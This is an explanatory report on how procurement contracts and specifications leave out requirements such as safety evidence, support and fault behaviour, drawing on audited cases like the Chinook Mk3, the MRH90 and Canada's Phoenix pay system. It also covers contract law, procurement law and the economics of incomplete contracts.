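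The Supreme Court unanimously restored Højgaard's liability. Lord Neuberger, who gave the judgment, reasoned that courts generally give full effect to a promised result even when the customer has specified or approved the design. A contractor who agrees to follow a design and achieve a result takes the risk that the design can't achieve it. Where two terms set different standards, the contractor must meet the more demanding one, because the other is only a minimum. Lord Neuberger would have reached the same conclusion without the contract's paragraph about minimum requirements. On this reading the terms did not conflict, so their order of precedence did not matter.

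If a contract cites a standard and also states the required result, the supplier may be responsible for an error in the standard. But E.ON's protection was narrower than a promise of 20 years suggests. The court did not decide whether Højgaard had promised that the foundations would last 20 years or only that a competent observer could expect the design to last that long, because the foundations met neither promise. The court also said the contract would normally bar claims for failures that appeared more than two years after handover, so E.ON might well have had to pay for the repairs itself if the joints had held for three years.

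The ruling applies in the United Kingdom, and the outcome under each contract depends on its wording. In American law, by contrast, a buyer who prescribes a detailed design has generally borne the risk of defects in that design since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Spearin* (1918).

HSF Kramer suggests that contractors may try to charge for the risk of errors in standards, and that buyers should refuse because such errors are rare. Even if they are, an error in a standard affects every project that relies on it, so a contractor with several such projects could face all the claims at once. A small contractor might go out of business before paying them. E.ON's result clause is also harder to copy for safety, because both sides can recognise "twenty years" as a result but not the tug's "work safely around ground staff". A successful claim after an accident also doesn't undo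 an injury.

### Layers of safety standards

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the most general layer of safety standards for electronics and software. It covers electrical and programmable systems that perform safety functions in any industry. The developer analyses the hazards, decides which functions will control them, and assigns each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, level 2 corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 4 to less than one per hundred million hours.

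Sector standards adapt this scheme. IEC 62061, for example, applies it to the control systems of machinery and uses only levels 1 to 3. Product standards are narrower than sector standards. ISO 3691-4, for instance, covers driverless industrial trucks, which are similar to the airport's tug. A product standard can list the functions such a vehicle needs, like detecting a person in its path, and set a reliability level for each.

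The product standard is the most useful for an airport to cite because it leaves the least to interpretation. It may also rest on the most assumptions about the site. A standard written for warehouses may not suit a wet apron with moving aircraft. A contract that cites only the product standard may include the general one only as a second- or third-tier reference, if at all. Under the American rule, a supplier could then treat the general standard as guidance.

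These standards also contain two different sorts of requirement. For hardware, engineers can estimate a failure rate, because components wear out at rates they can measure. Software doesn't wear out. It fails because somebody made a mistake in it, and nobody can measure in advance how many mistakes remain. For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods of work, including reviews, coding rules and analysis of the code, and expects more of them at higher levels. (Machine learning fits this scheme badly, because developers don't write out the learned behaviour.)

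A certificate of conformity with such methods is evidence that the developer followed them. Following them makes a safe product more likely, because careful work catches mistakes, but the certificate does not measure the product or prove that the developer chose the right function.

The earlier Chinook upgrade, the Mk2, shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. According to the National Audit Office, the government's test centre at Boscombe Down wanted to verify the helicopter's engine-control software, and its contractor analysed the code line by line. After checking 18 per cent of the lines, the contractor had found 21 anomalies in the most serious category, where good software should have few or none, and 154 in the next. It stopped because the way the software was written made it impossible to verify fully by this method.

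The ministry then ended the analysis contract on the grounds that this kind of analysis was Boscombe Down's own policy, not a requirement of the defence standards. The organisation responsible for the design reviewed the anomalies and judged that none endangered airworthiness. Boscombe Down still advised that rewriting the software was essential. The ministry limited the helicopter's weight to what it could carry on one engine, and gave full clearance only in 1998, after the manufacturer improved the software.

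The analysis didn't prove the helicopter was unsafe, and the ministry may have been right to clear it. But meeting the standards could not have settled the argument, because the standards did not require the evidence the testers thought they needed. A buyer who wants such evidence has to ask for it explicitly.

Approval by an outside inspector can mislead in a similar way. On the helicopter carrier HMS Ocean, the material in a propeller-shaft bearing turned out to be 50 per cent undersized for its load, although surveyors had inspected and accepted it.

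### Stating results or prescribing details

If cited standards can be outdated, contradictory or wrong, buyers might prefer to drop most of them and state the result they need instead. This was the main purpose of Perry's memorandum of 29 June 1994. It required the Department of Defense to buy new systems and major upgrades against performance specifications. Where that was impractical, purchasing staff were to use a non-government standard. They could use a military specification or standard only as a last resort and with a waiver from a senior official.

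Perry wanted commercial technology at commercial prices. A manufacturer that must rearrange its factory to follow military process rules may decline to bid, or charge for a separate production line. A performance requirement lets it offer what it already makes. Perry also told programme managers to question the needs behind the standards, because he believed the problem of unique military systems began with those needs.

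GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) noted that the department had already spent more than 20 years trying to rely less on military specifications, with only modest success. Readers may have taken the new instruction too far. According to the National Academies, many read it as an order to rescind the military's own standards, although it allowed for exceptions. For example, the director of the naval nuclear propulsion programme kept the authority to choose that programme's specifications.

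In the memorandum, Perry favored requirements stated as results, but he also ordered the services to reduce direct oversight by replacing some testing and inspection with process controls and non-government standards. The contract would then specify more of what the product must do, while the buyer would collect less direct evidence that it did so.

Five years later, Litton/PRC did a study for the department on whether the change had taken hold. Its staff collected solicitations advertised between 15 and 26 June 1998 and examined 25 of them. They judged that 22 described the product or service in performance terms, and only three cited any military specifications. This surprised them because they had expected solicitations to repeat the new policy but continue the old practice.

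The figure of 22 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sample covers only two weeks, leaves out solicitations the staff could not obtain, and includes purchases of pagers and a baling machine. The staff inferred from the solicitations that performance requirements were reaching contracts, without examining any signed ones. The 25 solicitations also contained 29 citations of military standards, 19 of them mandatory, and 30 citations of non-government standards, 23 of them mandatory. A solicitation can therefore describe its product in performance terms while the documents it cites prescribe much of the detail. Litton/PRC did not judge whether the new style produced better purchases for most of the solicitations, because too little time had passed.

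Some suppliers prefer detailed requirements to design freedom. The Defense Standardization Program, which manages American military specifications, publishes a question from an official who works with makers of components and materials. These firms build from drawings and often don't know where a part will be used, or the part may have several uses. The official and the firms agree that checking such an item against detailed requirements is easier, quicker and cheaper, and they ask how to persuade specification writers not to cancel a good document.

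The programme agrees with them for some items. In its reply, it explains that the reform first targeted standards for manufacturing and management, not specifications for individual items, and still allows detailed specifications where they are the best solution.

Apart from cost, the component makers are right that a supplier can turn a required result into a design only if it knows enough about the setting. The maker of a bracket who doesn't know whether it will hold a lamp or a fuel line cannot work out how strong it must be, so whoever does know has to supply the dimensions and the material. The supplier of a driverless tug knows the scanner and the brakes, but has to guess about the apron if the contract states only the required performance. The airport knows the slopes, the weather and the habits of its loaders, but would have to guess about scanners to prescribe a detailed design.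 The airport would do better to state the result, describe the apron in the contract, and prescribe a design only where it has a reason it can write down.

### What the law requires now

Procurement law gives public buyers less freedom than private ones in how they describe what they want. Its rules exist mainly to keep competition open, so they favour specifying results over designs.

In the European Union, Article 42 of Directive 2014/24 lets a public buyer describe a purchase by performance or function, by citing standards, or both. A performance requirement must be precise enough for bidders to know what the buyer wants. The directive ranks the standards a buyer can cite, with national standards that implement European ones at the top. The buyer must add "or equivalent" to each citation, so a bidder may depart from the standard if it can prove that its solution is equally good. The European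 Commission planned to propose a replacement for the directive in 2026, but Article 42 applies until a new law takes effect.

Section 56 of the United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025, is stricter about designs. Buyers may not specify a design or descriptive characteristics where they could appropriately specify performance or function. They may cite a British standard only if it adopts an international equivalent or if none exists, and they must accept equivalent standards from elsewhere.

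Both laws require the buyer to judge whether two things are equivalent, which is manageable for the strength of steel bars but much harder for safety processes. If a tug supplier offers a different method of checking its software, the airport needs someone who understands what the original method was meant to detect.

In the United States, the written rule currently differs from the rule in use. *Subpart 11.1* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) ranks the requirements documents that agencies can choose from, with those mandated by law first, followed by performance-oriented documents, detailed designs, and certain other government standards. It also directs agencies to use standards from private bodies instead of government ones unless this would be unlawful or impractical.

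But the government is rewriting the regulation. On 18 June 2025 it released a replacement for Part 11 (FAR Council, *New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025), and agencies could adopt the new text before it became a formal rule. The National Archives did so on 25 July, when its chief acquisition officer told staff to follow it instead of the codified text (Wilkerson, *Class Deviation (CD) in Support of Executive Order (EO) 14275*, 2025). Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the replacement texts, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. Formal rulemaking started on 23 June 2026 with proposals for 20 parts of the regulation (*FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, 2026). The White House budget office called this the first of three releases (OMB, 2026).

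The new Part 11, which the government publishes as *FAR Overhaul*, drops the order of precedence but keeps the preference for private standards. Agencies are to state their needs, as far as practicable, as functions, performance or essential physical characteristics. They should treat standards as guidance at first and decide which ones to apply, and how to tailor them, as the design develops. This makes sense for a new kind of vehicle, because early trials can show which parts of a standard suit the site. But someone must make the final choice and write it into the contract before the supplier starts production, or the standards will still be only guidance when the vehicles arrive.

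## Which functions do specifications most often leave out?

Specifications tend to leave out things that the main function depends on, and seldom the main function itself. The Chinook Mk3 could fly, and Phoenix, the pay system that the Canadian government launched in 2016, could issue pay. Five kinds of omission stand out in published audits: evidence that the product is safe, allowance for how ordinary people will use it, the support that keeps it running, jobs that the old system did, and behaviour when something goes wrong. This list comes from individual cases, because nobody seems to have counted omissions across a representative set of contracts.

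### Evidence that the product is safe

In 1995 the UK Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the 14 Chinook helicopters it was buying would be built to an enhanced standard, the Mk3, for special forces. The eight were to have a longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation. They were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998. According to the National Audit Office's 2004 report, the displays for the new equipment turned out not to fit in the existing cockpit. The Royal Netherlands Air Force flew Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, which might have solved the problem, but the programme could not afford it. The ministry settled for a hybrid of the old analogue cockpit and the new digital displays.

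A pilot in cloud depends entirely on the instruments, so the ministry needed proof that the software behind them was sound. Under British defence standards, this meant analysing the code and its documentation. The ministry left this analysis out of the contract because it expected to base its safety case on the hybrid cockpit's similarity to the Dutch one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. But the Dutch cockpit proved too different to serve as evidence for the hybrid, which no other aircraft had.

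After delivery, the ministry could not show that the flight instruments met the standards, so it allowed the helicopters to fly only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where the pilot could manage by looking out of the window. Under these restrictions, they could be used only for limited flight trials. In 2004 the auditors reported that making the Mk3s at least as capable as an ordinary Chinook would cost about £127 million more and take until mid-2007 at the earliest.

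The ministry tried to make the Mk3s operational through a technical programme called Fix to Field. By March 2007 it urgently needed more helicopters in Afghanistan, so it cancelled the programme and decided to convert the Mk3s, a special version for which it had paid extra, to the ordinary Mk2 standard. It signed the main contract that December. The National Audit Office reported in 2008 that the total cost, from the original purchase to the end of the conversion, would be about £422 million. FlightGlobal reported that deliveries were planned from mid-2009 through 2010.

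The total is £163 million more than the original estimate, but the missing requirement doesn't account for all of the increase. Some of the money bought a night-vision package for other Chinooks, which had to do the Mk3s' work in the meantime. The ministry also chose the conversion in a hurry. It did not ask Boeing, the manufacturer, what the work would cost or how long it would take, and the estimate later grew by 70 per cent, according to the UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). The other six helicopters in the 1995 order, which the ministry left unmodified, had flown satisfactorily since delivery, according to the same page, so Boeing and the basic helicopter were not the problem.

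MPs on the Public Accounts Committee blamed the decision to buy the helicopters without securing access to the source code, while the auditors blamed the lack of a requirement to analyse it. A buyer needs both the right to read the code and a requirement that someone analyse it, because neither achieves much without the other.

Even both might not have been enough for the Mk3. The auditors warned that the analysis might fail because the software was old and did not suit the necessary techniques. But if the ministry had demanded the analysis in 1995, it would probably have learned this before anyone built the cockpit. It could then have found the money for the Dutch version or bought 14 ordinary helicopters. A requirement for evidence can therefore be worth writing even if no supplier can meet it, because the buyer finds out while it can still change what it buys.

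The ministry already had reason to worry about Chinook software when it ordered the Mk3s, because it was still in dispute with its own test centre, Boscombe Down, over the Mk2's engine software. Boscombe Down had advised against clearing the Mk2 in October 1993, but the ministry was free to overrule it because the defence standards did not require the code analysis that Boscombe Down wanted. For the Mk3, the standards did bind the ministry, but the contract did not require the supplier to meet them.

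The ministry paid £143 million to upgrade 32 Chinooks. The National Audit Office put the cost of Boscombe Down's trials at about £1 million. Analysing the Mk2 software accounted for roughly £100,000 of that, less than a thousandth of the price of the upgrade. Rewriting the software so that someone could finish the analysis would have cost more.

According to the auditors, the ministry's decision on the Mk2 did little harm. Under the precautionary weight limit, the helicopter could carry 26.5 per cent less than the requirement, but 90 per cent of operations stayed within the limit anyway. The upgrade arrived on time and under budget.

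Documents published in Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) describe one anomaly in the backup channel of the Chinook's engine controller as "positively dangerous". The code there worked only because of an undocumented feature of the processor. The firm that wrote the software gave an assurance that the code behaved correctly, but this did not satisfy the analysts. Collins reports in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate* that some specialists also believe software problems contributed to the 1994 Chinook crash on the Mull of Kintyre, which killed 29 people. This remains unproven. The dispute over the code is hard for outsiders to resolve because nobody finished the analysis that might have resolved it.

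### How ordinary people use it

Specialist testers can miss problems that ordinary users will find. In the Sea King Mk3a, for example, service pilots pushed the seat so far forward that they knocked the autopilot off. Some service pilots had taken part in the trials, but not enough to expose the problem. According to the auditors, testers tend to come from the most experienced operators, who may react differently when something unexpected happens and are skilled enough to handle equipment in ways that an ordinary operator would not. After the Sea King trials, the test organisation made it a policy to involve users as fully as possible.

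The Sea King problem affected six helicopters, and the manufacturer fixed it at no charge. A similar gap in an order for army trucks cost more. In June 1988 the ministry ordered 846 RB44 trucks from Reynolds Boughton for about £25 million. The contract provided for trials of the first ten before the ministry committed to the rest. The trials raised concerns about the brakes. The ministry paid £940,000 for changes to the brakes and gearbox, and the modified trucks passed in May 1990.

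Less than a year later, army units that had received their trucks began to report braking faults. The ministry tested 18 trucks and found half unsatisfactory. Reynolds Boughton argued that new brakes need some use before they work properly, and the ministry accepted this because the army was hardly driving the trucks. But the faults continued. By August 1993 army engineers had found that 37 of 57 trucks tended to veer left when braking at 35 mph, and that December the army took every RB44 off the road.

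The investigators found that the army had stopped maintaining the trucks it kept in storage, and that some units were following the wrong maintenance procedures. The manufacturer, Reynolds Boughton, pointed out that the truck had passed its trials. The ministry replied that the design was at fault. Both were partly right. Reynolds Boughton spent about £250,000, and the ministry spent about £1.5 million, plus £1.7 million for extra storage. The ministry's total was about an eighth of the price of the trucks.

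The repair included modifications that made the truck less sensitive to poor maintenance, which suggests that the army had needed this from the beginning. An army truck may stand in a shed for months and then go to a mechanic who has the wrong instructions, but the ten trial vehicles were new and presumably well looked after. The contract could have included a requirement such as "the vehicle shall brake in a straight line after six months in storage and one missed service", although its writer would have had to admit that the army sometimes misses a service. The trials could then have tested it.

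Specifications can also leave out the need to fit users' bodies and clothing. The requirements for Australia's MRH90, a transport helicopter for its army and navy, did not specify how wide the troop seats should be. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Multi-Role Helicopter Program*, the supplier later had to redesign the seats to fit soldiers wearing their patrol equipment.

### The support that keeps it running

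The seats were a minor problem compared with the rest of the MRH90 programme. In June 2005 the Australian Department of Defence signed a contract worth A$912 million for 12 helicopters and an interim support system. To stay within the approved budget, it had removed several items from the order:

- simulators for training the crews
- a centre for maintaining the software
- a ground system for managing missions
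- a unit to support the helicopter's electronic defences
- a helicopter fitted with instruments for flight tests

The auditors considered these items critical for training and operating from ships. The omission soon became apparent because the helicopters could not do their job without these items. In April 2006, before the first helicopter had arrived, the government approved another A$206 million, more than a fifth of the original contract price, for missing parts of the support system, including a simulator and training equipment for mechanics.

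The department would have had to pay for simulators anyway, so much of the A$206 million was probably a postponed cost rather than a loss. The harm was that the 2005 price made the helicopters look affordable within a budget that did not cover everything needed to use them. The department also had to negotiate for the missing items with a supplier it had already chosen.

A separate maintenance contract included targets and incentives for keeping the helicopters serviceable, but none that applied before enough fully developed helicopters were in operational service. Because the supplier delivered late and the design was immature, the department could not use the incentives until June 2013, nearly eight years after signing the contract. In January 2012, each flying hour required 97 hours of routine maintenance work. By April 2014 the average had fallen to 27, which the auditors still considered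 high.

The drafters had assumed that deliveries would go to plan, so the contract gave the department the least control when they did not. The airport could make the same mistake with its baggage tugs if it sets a target for average availability "once all eight vehicles are in service", because the target would not apply if only three arrived. A target that applies to each tug from the day the airport accepts it would avoid this.

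### Jobs that the old system did

By 2009 the Canadian government was paying 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies with a 40-year-old system, which it decided to replace. In June 2011 its purchasing department hired IBM to adapt a commercial pay package into a new system called Phoenix. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes what happened to the list of functions.

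In the spring of 2012, IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The department did not consider asking for more money. Instead, its executives worked with IBM to cut the project to fit the budget, and removed or deferred more than 100 important pay-processing functions. They planned to add these only after all 101 organisations had moved to Phoenix.

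One omitted function was processing retroactive pay. If an employee fills in for her manager in March and the paperwork arrives in May, the government owes her the difference in pay for two months. This happens constantly in a large workforce, so a pay system that can't handle it will build up a backlog from the first week.

The department had identified 984 functions that its pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors, needed by the launch dates in February and April 2016. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found that 30 were missing because the department had removed or deferred them. Of the other 81, 20 per cent had failed the department's own tests, and nobody had retested them. Roughly two fifths of the functions reviewed were therefore either missing or had failed their last test. The report doesn't explain how the auditors chose the 111, so that share may not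 apply to all 984.

By June 2017, Phoenix had more than 494,500 outstanding pay requests and over C$520 million in outstanding overpayments and underpayments. About half of employees had an error in their pay on one payday that April. Ottawa Business Journal's *Cost to fix Phoenix pay system to surpass $540 million* gives an early projection that repairs would cost C$540 million and take three years, and the Auditor General's warning that they would cost more and take longer. The projected cost was about four and a half times the C$119 million gap that the executives had tried to close. A government witness acknowledged to a Canadian House of Commons committee that cost and deadlines had taken priority and that "poor decisions were made".

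The missing functions were especially damaging because the government had also reduced the number of people who could do the work by hand. It eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser positions and created 550 positions at a new pay centre, 460 of them for advisers. It expected automation to make up the difference, but the automation did not arrive. A list of the old software's functions would have understated what the new system had to do, because advisers had done some of the work themselves, using their knowledge of how to work around the software.

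Some omissions affected a smaller group. In July 2013 the executives removed IBM's obligation to customise the software for employees with disabilities. These employees later reported difficulty reading their pay information, a problem that an average error rate would not measure.

The old system isn't always a complete guide to what the new one needs, though, because a buyer who copies its functions also copies its limits. The MRH90 lacks a device for catching and securing a helicopter on a pitching deck, which would help it operate from frigates and destroyers in rough seas. When the auditors raised this, the Australian department replied that the Sea King had done the same job well without one. That may be a good reason to save the money, or Sea King crews may just have learned to put up with the difficulty.

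Listing functions one at a time can also leave out the need to use them together, which the old crews took for granted. The MRH90 specification called for a gun mount that would fit in each cabin doorway. But soldiers also have to get in and out through those doorways, and they can't safely slide down a rope from one with a gun in it. The auditors found that the department knew what a battlefield helicopter has to do but did not turn this knowledge into adequate specifications. By April 2014 it had accepted that the MRH90 met 494 of 553 contract requirements, or 89 per cent, yet trials had not shown that the helicopter could achieve any of the 11 operational milestones that the army and navy had set. Part of this was due to defects that breached the contract, but the rest is harder to blame on the supplier.

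### Faults and abnormal conditions

Specifications usually describe a system that is working, but users also need to know what it will do when part of it fails. Engineers call this degraded operation. A lift that loses power should at least hold its position, and ideally reach the next floor and open its doors.

The department completed Phoenix's contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. The plan mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working. It had no scenario for Phoenix running but paying many people the wrong amount, which is what happened. All but one of its scenarios assumed that Phoenix would carry on while somebody solved the problem, without specifying who or how.

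A contract specification could easily have a gap similar to the one in this plan. Partial failure is harder to imagine and describe than total failure because it can take thousands of forms, and the people affected may not notice it at first. For a pay system, a useful requirement might have been that the department could return any group of employees to the old system within one pay period if the error rate in their pay exceeded a stated limit. Keeping the old system and enough advisers ready would have cost money, and the budget was already C$119 million short, which probably explains why nobody proposed such a requirement.

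Buyers sometimes specify a fallback and then delete it. The High Velocity Missile, a British air-defence weapon, was meant to have two "reversionary" modes that would let soldiers fire it from the shoulder or a light stand as well as from a vehicle. The aiming unit for both modes repeatedly failed its trials. For budgetary reasons, the ministry deleted the two modes from its first order and put them off until a later one. It kept the older Javelin missile in use to limit the loss. The vehicle version entered service in 1995, but the ministry was still negotiating the order that would include the other modes when the auditors reported in 2000.

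The specification for the MRH90 helicopter left significant gaps in its requirements for one abnormal condition, a crash. When the Australian department was writing it, the American military standard on how well a helicopter should protect people in a crash was inactive. The department's own design manual described some principles but set no standard. The auditors thought the drafters could have turned those principles into broad requirements.

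This could happen to any buyer who writes a specification by citing standards. If the standard on a subject has been withdrawn, the drafter may find nothing in force to cite and leave the subject out.

The missing text harmed the MRH90 less than one might expect, because the countries that developed the original helicopter had designed it to a modified version of the American standard. The Australian department was comfortable with the overall result and knew of no aircraft that met the standard in full. But it had earlier preferred the competing S-70M Black Hawk, partly for its crash protection. It later identified modifications that would improve the MRH90's protection, and the chief of the army sought waivers for several shortfalls. The audit gives no separate cost for this gap.

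Even a sensible rule for handling faults may need exceptions. The airport might require a driverless tug to stop if it loses contact with the control centre. This protects a loader walking in front of it, but if the tug is crossing a taxiway, it will stop in the path of an aircraft. The requirement needs to cover where the tug should stop as well as when.

### How common are these omissions?

Two older studies of software and control systems suggest that missing or mistaken requirements are a major source of danger. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the assembled Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the system needed to work, or because the developers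 misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. Lutz recommended explicit requirements for how software should respond to unexpected inputs, the fifth omission above.

*Out of Control*, first published in 1995 by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, traced 34 incidents involving industrial control systems to the stage at which the main cause arose. Fifteen, or 44 per cent, came from an inadequate specification. Seven came from changes made after the system was in use, five from design and implementation, five from operation and maintenance, and two from installation.

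The 44 per cent figure comes from only 34 incidents, so the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way even if they were a random sample. They were not, because the sample included only incidents that the regulator knew about and could investigate in enough detail. Lutz's sample is larger, but it comes from two spacecraft built by one organisation and includes only errors that the tests caught.

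A buyer can't learn from a sample of failures how many contracts leave out something important, or how likely such an omission is to cause harm, because the sample contains no contracts that turned out well.

As a made-up example of how much this matters, suppose 34 out of 1,000 contracts end in an accident, and the specification was inadequate in 15 of those 34.

| | If 30 specifications were inadequate | If 600 specifications were inadequate |
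|---|---|---|
| Share of all contracts | 3% | 60% |
| Accidents with an inadequate specification | 15 of 30 (50%) | 15 of 600 (2.5%) |
| Accidents with an adequate specification | 19 of 970 (2%) | 19 of 400 (4.8%) |
| Share of accidents with an inadequate specification | 44% | 44% |

In the first column, inadequate specifications are rare and extremely dangerous. In the second, they are normal, and contracts with them have accidents less often than contracts without them. An investigator who sees only the 34 accidents gets 44 per cent in both cases, so can't tell which column is correct.

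Hindsight adds to the problem, because after almost any accident somebody can think of a requirement that would have prevented it and call it missing. The drafter had to choose among thousands of possible requirements without knowing which would matter. Audit cases are also biased, because public auditors tend to examine large projects, often ones already in trouble, and private buyers rarely publish their mistakes.

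A better estimate would start with contracts chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. The National Audit Office's 2000 survey came closer to this because it sampled accepted equipment whether or not it had failed. It found criteria that fell short of the requirement in one third of cases, but it did not sort the gaps by type, so it can't show whether buyers leave out support more often than safety evidence, or how often either omission does harm.

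For a single purchase, a buyer can compare its list of needs with the contract. The auditors did this for the Chinook Mk3. The ministry had listed 100 "essential elements", and the contract specified 32 of them. Another 23, such as the ability to carry troops, came with any Chinook. The ministry knew when it signed that the helicopters would not meet the full requirement, and it planned to add some of the remaining 45 once the technology was ready. For most of the 45, it could find no record of why nobody had arranged to buy them, although a shortage of money seems to have played a large part.

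## Why do careful buyers still leave things out, and who pays?

Lack of money explains some of the omissions in the Chinook Mk3 contract, but a well-funded buyer would leave things out too. Economists mostly treat incomplete contracts as a normal result of the cost of writing contracts.

Someone has to think of an event before writing a clause about it, which takes time, and engineers and lawyers then have to agree on the wording. Some events remain hard to describe however long they work at it, such as loaders taking more risks around a driverless tug as they get used to it.

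Both sides can see other results but can't prove them to a court. The airport's dispatcher and the supplier's engineer might watch a baggage tug for an afternoon and agree that it drives too aggressively near people. If the supplier later denied this, a judge who hadn't seen the tug drive would have little evidence to rely on. Economists call such a result observable but not verifiable, and a clause that depends on one is of little use in a dispute.

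### When a clause is worth writing

A simple rule covers the cost of foresight and drafting. Write the clause if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the event, L is the cost that the clause would save the buyer if the event happened, and C is the cost of preparing the clause.

Suppose the airport's engineer wonders whether the fluid that crews spray on icy aircraft will coat the tugs' scanners and stop the whole fleet. In this invented example, replacing the scanners and hiring drivers for the winter would cost £2 million. Finding out what the scanners can tolerate, agreeing on a test and drafting the clause would cost £60,000, so the clause is worth writing if the chance of the fleet stopping is above 3 per cent. At 5 per cent, the clause would save £100,000 on average, which is more than it costs, but at 2 per cent it would save only £40,000, and the airport does better to leave it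 out and accept the risk.

In the 2 per cent case, an auditor will find after a bad winter that the airport lost £2 million when a £60,000 clause would have prevented the loss. Leaving out the clause was still sensible when the airport made the decision. If the engineer can think of 200 such possibilities, clauses for all of them would cost £12 million, which is probably more than the tugs cost.

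The saving also depends on whether the airport can prove a breach. If it has only an even chance of doing so, the clause in the 5 per cent case is worth £50,000 and no longer pays for itself. The supplier may also raise its price to cover the added risk, and the airport should add that increase to C.

The rule can't be applied to events nobody has thought of, because there is no p to enter. In the level-crossing example, the railway never considered whether trains might get faster. A buyer can keep money in reserve for surprises in general, but it can't draft a clause about an event it hasn't thought of. Even when the airport has foreseen an event, it can hardly tell a 2 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance for a new kind of vehicle, so the rule is most useful when that difference wouldn't change the answer.

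The rule can also mislead because L includes only the buyer's own losses. Suppose the blinded scanners could also injure loaders, costing them and their families another £3 million that the airport would never have to pay. At a 2 per cent chance, the clause now saves an average of £100,000 across everyone affected, so it is worth its £60,000 cost. But the airport itself still saves only £40,000 on average, so it leaves the clause out. Liability law and safety regulation exist partly to make buyers take such losses into account.

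Similarly, in a large organisation, the official who has to find £60,000 this year may well have changed jobs by the time the £2 million is due.

### Paying for changes

If gaps are unavoidable, the buyer needs a way to fill them after signing. Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis modelled this problem in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), drawing on how private construction firms write their contracts.

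The buyer in their model first decides how much to spend on the design. A more complete design costs more but is less likely to need changing. The buyer also decides whether to pay a fixed price or to reimburse the supplier's costs and add a fee, an arrangement known as cost-plus.

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier keeps whatever it saves, so it tries to keep costs down. But when the design turns out to be wrong, the two sides have to negotiate a price for the change, and the supplier knows better than the buyer what the change will cost. Some worthwhile changes never happen as a result. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer asks for the change and pays what it costs, but the supplier has little reason to keep that cost down.

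Suppose, for example, that a fixed price leads the supplier to save £500,000, but each change under it wastes £100,000 in delay and argument. With two changes, the fixed price is £300,000 better than cost-plus. With twelve, it is £700,000 worse, so buyers should be most wary of fixing the price of a design that will need many changes. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that simple projects suit a nearly complete design and a fixed price, while complex projects suit a less complete design and cost-plus.

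Earlier theories of procurement focused on suppliers that know their own costs and conceal them. In this model, neither side knows at first what will go wrong. That is plausible for the soil under a new building, but less so for a tug that the supplier has already sold to five other airports, since the supplier may have learned from those sales what goes wrong.

In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014), Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis later used highway paving contracts in California to estimate the cost of changes. A contractor that expects the plans to change adds the expected cost of disruption and haggling to its bid. They compared bids on projects whose plans later changed by different amounts, and used a model of bidding to separate this effect from others. They estimated that these adaptation costs, which exclude the price of the changed work itself, made up 7.5 to 14 per cent of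 the winning bid. The bidders' profit from weak competition and private information was much smaller.

On a £10 million road, adaptation costs would be between £750,000 and £1.4 million, and the buyer pays for them in advance because contractors include them in their bids. The estimate assumes that contractors can roughly foresee which plans will change. Paving is also fairly routine, so the percentages are a poor guide to a helicopter contract, although disputes over one are unlikely to cost less.

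### What the supplier knows and what the buyer measures

Jean Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009) treats thinking as the main expense. In his model, the buyer and supplier start with an obvious design that may be unsuitable, and each can spend money studying it further before signing. A supplier that finds a flaw may gain by keeping quiet, because it can charge for the correction later, when the buyer can no longer switch suppliers. A buyer that suspects this spends money looking for flaws.

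Some of that money is wasted from society's point of view. Finding a flaw early can avoid the expense of fixing it later, but part of the buyer's gain is money that would otherwise have gone to the supplier. Tirole therefore concludes that contracts can be too complete as well as too incomplete. If the tug's supplier has learned at another airport that de-icing fluid blinds the tug's scanners, the buyer might spend £60,000 discovering what the supplier could have told it for free. It would be cheaper to ask every bidder to disclose known limits and to make a false answer a breach of contract.

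Adding a clause can also do harm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who divides limited effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect their curiosity. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the best contract may pay a flat fee, even if the employer can measure the other tasks accurately.

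If the airport pays a bonus for every run under ten minutes, the supplier has a reason to make the tug pass closer to loaders, unless the contract also limits how close it may go. This applies only when speed and safety compete. If a better scanner makes the tug both faster and safer, rewarding speed could improve safety too.

### Who bears the loss

If the contract never required the missing feature, the buyer normally issues a change order, which instructs the supplier to do different or additional work for an adjusted price. The buyer pays for this work, as the Ministry of Defence did for the Type 996 radar. Other suppliers usually don't compete for it, because only the original supplier knows the product well enough to do it.

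If the product falls short of something the contract did require, the buyer can insist on a repair or grant a concession. In its 2000 survey, the National Audit Office found that the ministry did not always get money or any other benefit in return for its concessions. When it got nothing, the users bore the whole loss.

Urgency weakens the buyer's position. The Royal Air Force needed a laser designator called TIALD so badly that it accepted the equipment with a long list of concessions, but it required the contractor to fix the shortfalls at no extra charge. The contractor had fixed most of them by 2000. The RAF did less well with a simulator for its TriStar aircraft, which it started using for urgent training before formally accepting it. The simulator was ten months late, but the supplier, Thomson Training and Simulation, could argue that the ministry had no right to damages because the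 RAF had already benefited from using it.

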